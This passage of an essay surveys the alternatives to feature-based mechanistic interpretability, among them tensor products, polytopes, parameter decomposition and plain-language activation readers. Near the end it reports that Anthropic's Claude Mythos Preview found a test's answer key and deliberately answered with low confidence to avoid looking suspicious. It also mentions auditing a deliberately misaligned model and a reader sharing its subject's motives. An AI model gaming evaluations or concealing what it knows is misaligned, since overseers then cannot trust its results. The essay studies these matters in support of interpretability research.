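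Interpretability researchers adopted the addition from Smolensky's theory but mostly dropped the multiplication. One reason is that nobody could test it on language in 1990. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, quote Smolensky's remark that the learning rules of the time "do not seem powerful enough". Networks later learned language without anyone building roles into them, so the theory may have looked unnecessary.

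Another reason may be that the founders of mechanistic interpretability started with images. Each layer of InceptionV1 is a grid, so every activation already has a position, and the car detector's weights can directly encode windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Researchers who started with sentences would have had to think about word order almost immediately.

### Tensor products in language models

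McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn this structure on their own. They built a simple model from filler vectors, role vectors and one linear transformation, and trained it to approximate the vectors inside a network. They then replaced the network's vectors with the approximations and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They had to choose the possible roles in advance.

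The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends, the imitations gave the right output at least 97% of the time on average, for all 12 combinations of task and network design. Imitations that gave every letter the same role, and so contained no information about order, failed except for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task that doesn't depend on the original order. This is a good control because it shows that the method doesn't find information about position in every network.

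McCoy and colleagues also found tensor product structure in seven language models, and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, more closely on arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short programs and sentence rewriting. Replacing its vectors for the varying parts of the input, in every layer, lowered its accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The researchers could also edit the structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject, and the model then behaved as if the economists were the polite ones. Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

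McCoy and colleagues tested whether "cats as subject" and "cats as object" might be two separate features, each with its own direction, rather than a word bound to a role. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, separate features would take 200,000 directions, whereas binding needs only 10,020 vectors. When they trained the imitation, they left out some pairs, such as the letter C in third place. If every pair had an arbitrary direction, the imitation could place the missing letters only by chance, and with three missing letters it would be right one time in six. It did better than this for every network except one type on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

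A decoder trained to reconstruct complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer got 71% of them exactly right. When it was given the imitations, which it had never seen in training, it got 96% right. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model follows the tensor product scheme approximately, and that the imitations are a cleaner version of what the decoder had learned to decode.

The evidence is strong for the tasks they chose, but those tasks have short, regular inputs, where people already know which roles to expect. The roles that worked best in GPT-OSS were designed separately for each task, and analysing that model took over 3,000 hours of processor time. Several other binding schemes are special cases of the same formula, so a good imitation doesn't show which scheme a network uses.

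Part of the tensor product framing was absorbed, while the rest went untried until networks could learn language and is still untried on ordinary text. Tensor products conflict with the habit of treating each direction as a separate concept, but not with directions themselves, since a bound pair is a vector and the whole representation is still a sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no way to record that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" share the filler "cats", so it would list them as two unrelated latents.

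### Networks as systems in motion

In 2013 the neuroscientists David Sussillo and Omri Barak analysed recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and feed their activations back in as inputs. They treated such a network as a dynamical system, like a pendulum, and looked for its fixed points, states that stay the same from one step to the next. They also worked out how nearby states move. Their unit of analysis was a pattern of movement, which may involve every neuron.

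For example, suppose a single neuron doubles its activation at each step and then applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. If it starts at 0.1, its next values are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and it settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. Zero is also a fixed point, but any small disturbance moves the activation away from it. The neuron can therefore store one yes-or-no fact and recover it after a small disturbance. Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement on a larger scale in a network trained to store three such facts, which had eight stable states, one for each combination.

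Sharkey suggests that interpretability researchers may have overlooked this work because it was so close to neuroscience. Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's essay, gave a simpler explanation, that the method applies only to recurrent systems. He thought it probably couldn't be used on standard convolutional networks and wouldn't be straightforward to use even on many of today's recurrent AI systems. Sharkey accepted this but pointed out that a recurrent network is also a deep one if each time step counts as a layer.

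Shai's explanation seems right. The method looks for states that one update rule leaves unchanged, but each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so there is no single rule to analyse. Dynamical analysis largely fell out of use in interpretability when engineers stopped building most language models out of recurrent networks, a change that came from outside interpretability research. Neuroscientists still use the method.

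### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, a 2022 paper by Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, proposed dividing a network's possible inputs into regions and using these as the unit of analysis. The regions arise because many networks replace negative totals with zero. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and adds up two neurons, *x* − 1 and *x* − 2, each set to zero when negative. Its output is 0 when *x* is below 1, *x* − 1 when *x* is between 1 and 2, and 2*x* − 3 when *x* is above 2. Within each of these three regions, the output follows a straight line. With more inputs, the regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes.

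The proposal conflicts with the idea of features as directions. If a direction represents a concept, moving further along it should give more of that concept, but if regions matter, moving further may cross a border into a region where the network does something else. Black and colleagues reported that directions in image classifiers and language models do not in general keep one meaning, and that borders are denser where the meaning changes.

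There are far too many polytopes to study individually. Twenty neurons allow up to about a million patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a real layer has thousands of neurons. Researchers would have to group polytopes with similar effects, and their explanations would then rely on the groups rather than the polytopes. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, so there are no sharp borders between regions. SAEs, which several teams were developing at about the same time, gave researchers a list of candidate concepts they could read.

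Researchers dropped the polytope lens in favor of a more convenient tool, and the evidence against the lens is mostly that it was impractical. Its assumption that concepts occupy regions survives in SpaDE, the SAE that compares activations with learned points. Sharkey and Dan Braun, who helped write the polytope paper, went on to develop parameter decomposition.

### Splitting the weights

Braun and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition in 2025. It splits a network's weights into parts, which its developers call mechanisms. On this view, the mechanism is the fundamental unit, and a feature is only a property of the input that activates one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives their three criteria for a good set of parts. The parts should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and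 each should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity).

Minimality matters because the same weights can be split into parts in more than one way. For example, a table of weights that doubles both of its inputs turns (3, 0) into (6, 0). It can be split into a part that doubles the first input and a part that doubles the second. It can also be split into a part that writes the sum of the inputs to both outputs, and a part that writes the first input minus the second to the first output and the negative of that difference to the second. For (3, 0), the second pair of parts gives (3, 3) and (3, −3), which also add up to (6, 0).

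Both splits are faithful, and all four parts are equally simple. If every input has only one nonzero number, the first split is better because it uses one part at a time while the other always uses two. But if the inputs always look like (3, 3) or (3, −3), the split into sums and differences is better. So researchers have to consider the inputs as well as the weights when choosing between the splits.

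In theory, faithfulness solves some of the problems with SAEs. An SAE can always divide a concept more finely by adding latents, but the parts of a network have to add up to that network. Sharkey also argues that no mechanism can be left out, although a part may be more complicated than it should be.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that a decomposition can meet the three earlier criteria and still be just a list of memorised answers. It could have a separate part for each training example, which gives the right answer for that example and is useless elsewhere, plus one final part that makes everything add up. Each input would then use one part. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a fourth criterion, that switching off any combination of the unneeded parts, fully or partly, must not change the output. Nobody can try every combination,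 so they trained the parts against a program that searches for the most damaging ones.

They applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, of which they decomposed 28 million. They found about 10,000 active parts, and the model used about 205 of them at each position in a text. Many parts were easy to interpret. For example, two of them capture how an attention layer attends to the previous word, a behaviour spread over several attention heads. They also changed the model's emoticon predictions by manually editing one part.

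The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability when only the parts that the method marked as needed are switched on. Its prediction error was then 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With all the parts switched on, the error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The parts also passed the new test only against a weak search. A search of 20 steps did moderate damage to the predictions, but one of 320 steps ruined them completely, even though it could switch off only parts marked as unneeded.

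Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't desirable, because a determined opponent can combine thousands of tiny effects that never matter in practice. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough. This is a serious gap, because robustness distinguishes a real decomposition from a list of memorised answers.

### Larger models

In a forum post announcing the method, its developers called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Five months later, in *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on single weight matrices from larger models and got poor results. In their test, a language model is given five texts, four that activate one part and one that activates another, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

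| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues' own method ties each part of the weights to a feature in activation space. A single sparse code must both reconstruct the activations and determine which parts of the weights are switched on. Training compares the result with the matrix's output rather than the model's final output many layers later. When Cao and colleagues removed parts of the weights in Qwen-3-8B to change particular features, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended feature as when they removed random parts. For Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

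The comparison is not entirely fair. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method for whole models, but here a competing team ran it on one matrix at a time. The odd-one-out test also favours parts that switch on for similar texts, which Cao and colleagues get almost directly from the kind of code an SAE learns. Most importantly, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded parts can be switched off in any combination. That requirement was meant to rule out cheating, but it gave mixed or worse results, and dropping it helped them reach larger models.

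They did apply their method to a whole model, GPT-2 Small, and found parts that matched the known circuit for finishing "John gave a drink to". Removing two of these parts weakened the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. This is encouraging, but the right parts are easier to recognise when earlier researchers have described the circuit.

A reader of the forum post raised a different concern, that parameter decomposition works best on mechanisms a model uses rarely, while a model that was deceiving people might use the relevant mechanism almost constantly. One of the developers replied that the method can find parts that are always active, such as the two that look back to the previous word, and would struggle only if one layer had many such mechanisms, all active on every word of every text. In theory it should separate any that are sometimes inactive, but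 the developer did not know whether it could in practice.

### Whether this is a third wave

Sharkey suggested in 2025 that parameter decomposition might contribute to a third wave of mechanistic interpretability, following earlier waves focused on neurons and sparse dictionaries, but said it was not yet a third wave. A third wave would require methods that work on larger models, experiments showing that these methods solve the old problems, and a new consensus.

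Shai doubted that the difference was so deep. When he replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's description of parameter decomposition, he got an equally plausible description of what the field was already doing. Researchers already break activations into parts and check by experiment that those parts affect the output, so he asked why breaking up the weights was fundamentally different. Sharkey replied that a method designed to fix the second wave's problems was bound to resemble the second wave, but he still thought the new approach differed in important ways and would make terms like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

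Cao and colleagues' results support Shai. Their version of parameter decomposition works on larger models because it uses activation features to choose between possible splits, and they classify the transcoder, a second-wave tool, as a special case of parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also still look for sparse parts, draw attribution graphs and test explanations by removing parts. But Sharkey has a point about completeness, because one can check whether a set of weights adds up to the network, and there is no similar check for a list of latents. Parameter decomposition changes the unit of analysis and one standard of success but keeps most of the framework.

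Shai has a stake in this dispute too, since he works on another approach, which studies how networks track hidden states of the world. He suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often just mean that it has no good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, took roughly this position, asking what else to call a field with no "remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter.

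This is compatible with Sharkey's history, because researchers can share concepts that don't work well. It also matters more than the label, which Sharkey conceded probably makes little difference to what anyone should do. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, ranging from complete mechanistic understanding to models that interpret themselves, and write that the field's scope and standards are "still evolving". People with such different goals might reasonably disagree about whether the same paradigm is satisfactory.

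### Readers that answer in plain language

Other researchers have stopped splitting networks into parts and instead train a language model to describe what an activation means. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., December 2025), for example, trains models to answer questions about activations. The unit of analysis is then a whole activation vector, and the explanation is ordinary text.

Anthropic's version came out in May 2026. The motive, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), is that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description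 alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to supply examples of good explanations.

According to the paper's abstract, AI agents equipped with these readers did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. They could succeed without seeing its training data. This is an advance on Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, in which all the successful teams had access to the training data.

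Anthropic has also used a plain-language reader on one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview. During a test, the model came across the answer key. The reader's description of the model's activations included the idea that too much confidence would look suspicious, and the model then gave the correct answer with low confidence. An investigator with an SAE would have had to piece this together from separate latents.

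Like an SAE, the design encodes an activation in a restricted form and judges the encoding by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, but the encoding here is a paragraph instead of a short list of latents. In both cases, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. A description that mostly repeats the input text, for example, might help the second model rebuild the activation without revealing anything about what the network was computing. Anthropic acknowledges that the explanations aren't perfect.

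There are other reasons to be cautious about a plain-language reader. It is a network that nobody fully understands, and language models often guess when they lack the information. If it is a copy of the model under investigation, it may share that model's blind spots, or in the worst case its motives. It also can't explain how an activation came about. This may not matter to someone who wants a warning that a model is cheating, since they can check the warning by other means, but for someone who wants to know the mechanism, the reader is only a starting point.

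### New words for machine concepts

A method that explains a model in plain language can use only the words people already have. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that this is a basic obstacle, because machines probably divide up the world differently from people. They proposed inventing words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word would apply in many situations but still convey something precise.

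Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, until using the word in a prompt has the intended effect. They demonstrated this with one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied.

These examples show that a model can learn a new word for something people already understand. The more ambitious half of the proposal is to teach people a concept that only the machine has, and controlling the length of an answer is little evidence that this will work. Researchers could test it by showing people examples of a new word in use and asking them to predict what the model will do with it in new cases. If people can't, they still don't understand the concept the word refers to.

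New words for unfamiliar machine concepts would have no older words to displace, just as "intron" and "exon" had none in genetics. A replacement for "feature" would have to displace an established word, and would probably fall out of use as Benzer's "muton" did. But researchers have no procedure for identifying a machine concept comparable to the one that let biologists agree on whether a stretch of DNA was an intron. The proposal also stays within the founding framework, since each new word is a learned vector. It has hardly been tried beyond simple cases, so it is too early to call it a failure.

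### Parameter decomposition and the four tests

Parameter decomposition is the strongest of these rivals because it replaces the feature with a different unit and has an active team, public code and results on real language models. Tensor products have more impressive results, but they add structure to directions instead of replacing them. The four tests for a historical case are harder to apply here because the outcome is still undecided.

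The early preference for activations over weights was partly a habit inherited from neuroscience, but it also had technical reasons. Polysemantic neurons had made weights hard to read, and sparse coding offered a ready-made way to split activations. Researchers tried to split weights with a standard matrix technique as early as 2022, but Cao and colleagues describe the results of such methods as having limited interpretability.

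There are signs that the early focus on activations reinforces itself. Anyone can download a trained SAE, while a new parameter decomposition takes a lot of compute and careful tuning. Parameter decomposition is also judged by the measures used for activation methods. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their components with transcoders on sparsity and accuracy, and theirs do better when each method is trained in its usual way. The lead disappears when all the methods are trained towards the same objective, although theirs does better on objectives it was not trained on. But we lack evidence that researchers chose activations because others had, rather than because the methods for weights didn't work yet.

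The evidence is against strong lock-in, at least for established researchers. Sharkey changed his unit of study twice in about three years, from polytopes to sparse dictionaries in 2022 and then to parameter decomposition by 2025. The founders have also engaged with newcomers. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Chris Olah for a long correspondence about how parts of the weights interact, and several Anthropic researchers for detailed technical discussions. Most physicists didn't engage with Grete Hermann in this way. A student without Sharkey's reputation might find it harder to change, but nobody seems to have studied this.

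We don't yet know whether parameter decomposition is the better option. The version with the strictest standard has worked on a model with 67 million weights. The version that works on a model with 8 billion weights drops that standard and uses activation features again. Neither has yet outperformed simpler methods at a practical task such as uncovering a hidden goal. Parameter decomposition has had less than two years of work, mostly from one team, whereas many laboratories worked on SAEs for several years before their limits became clear.
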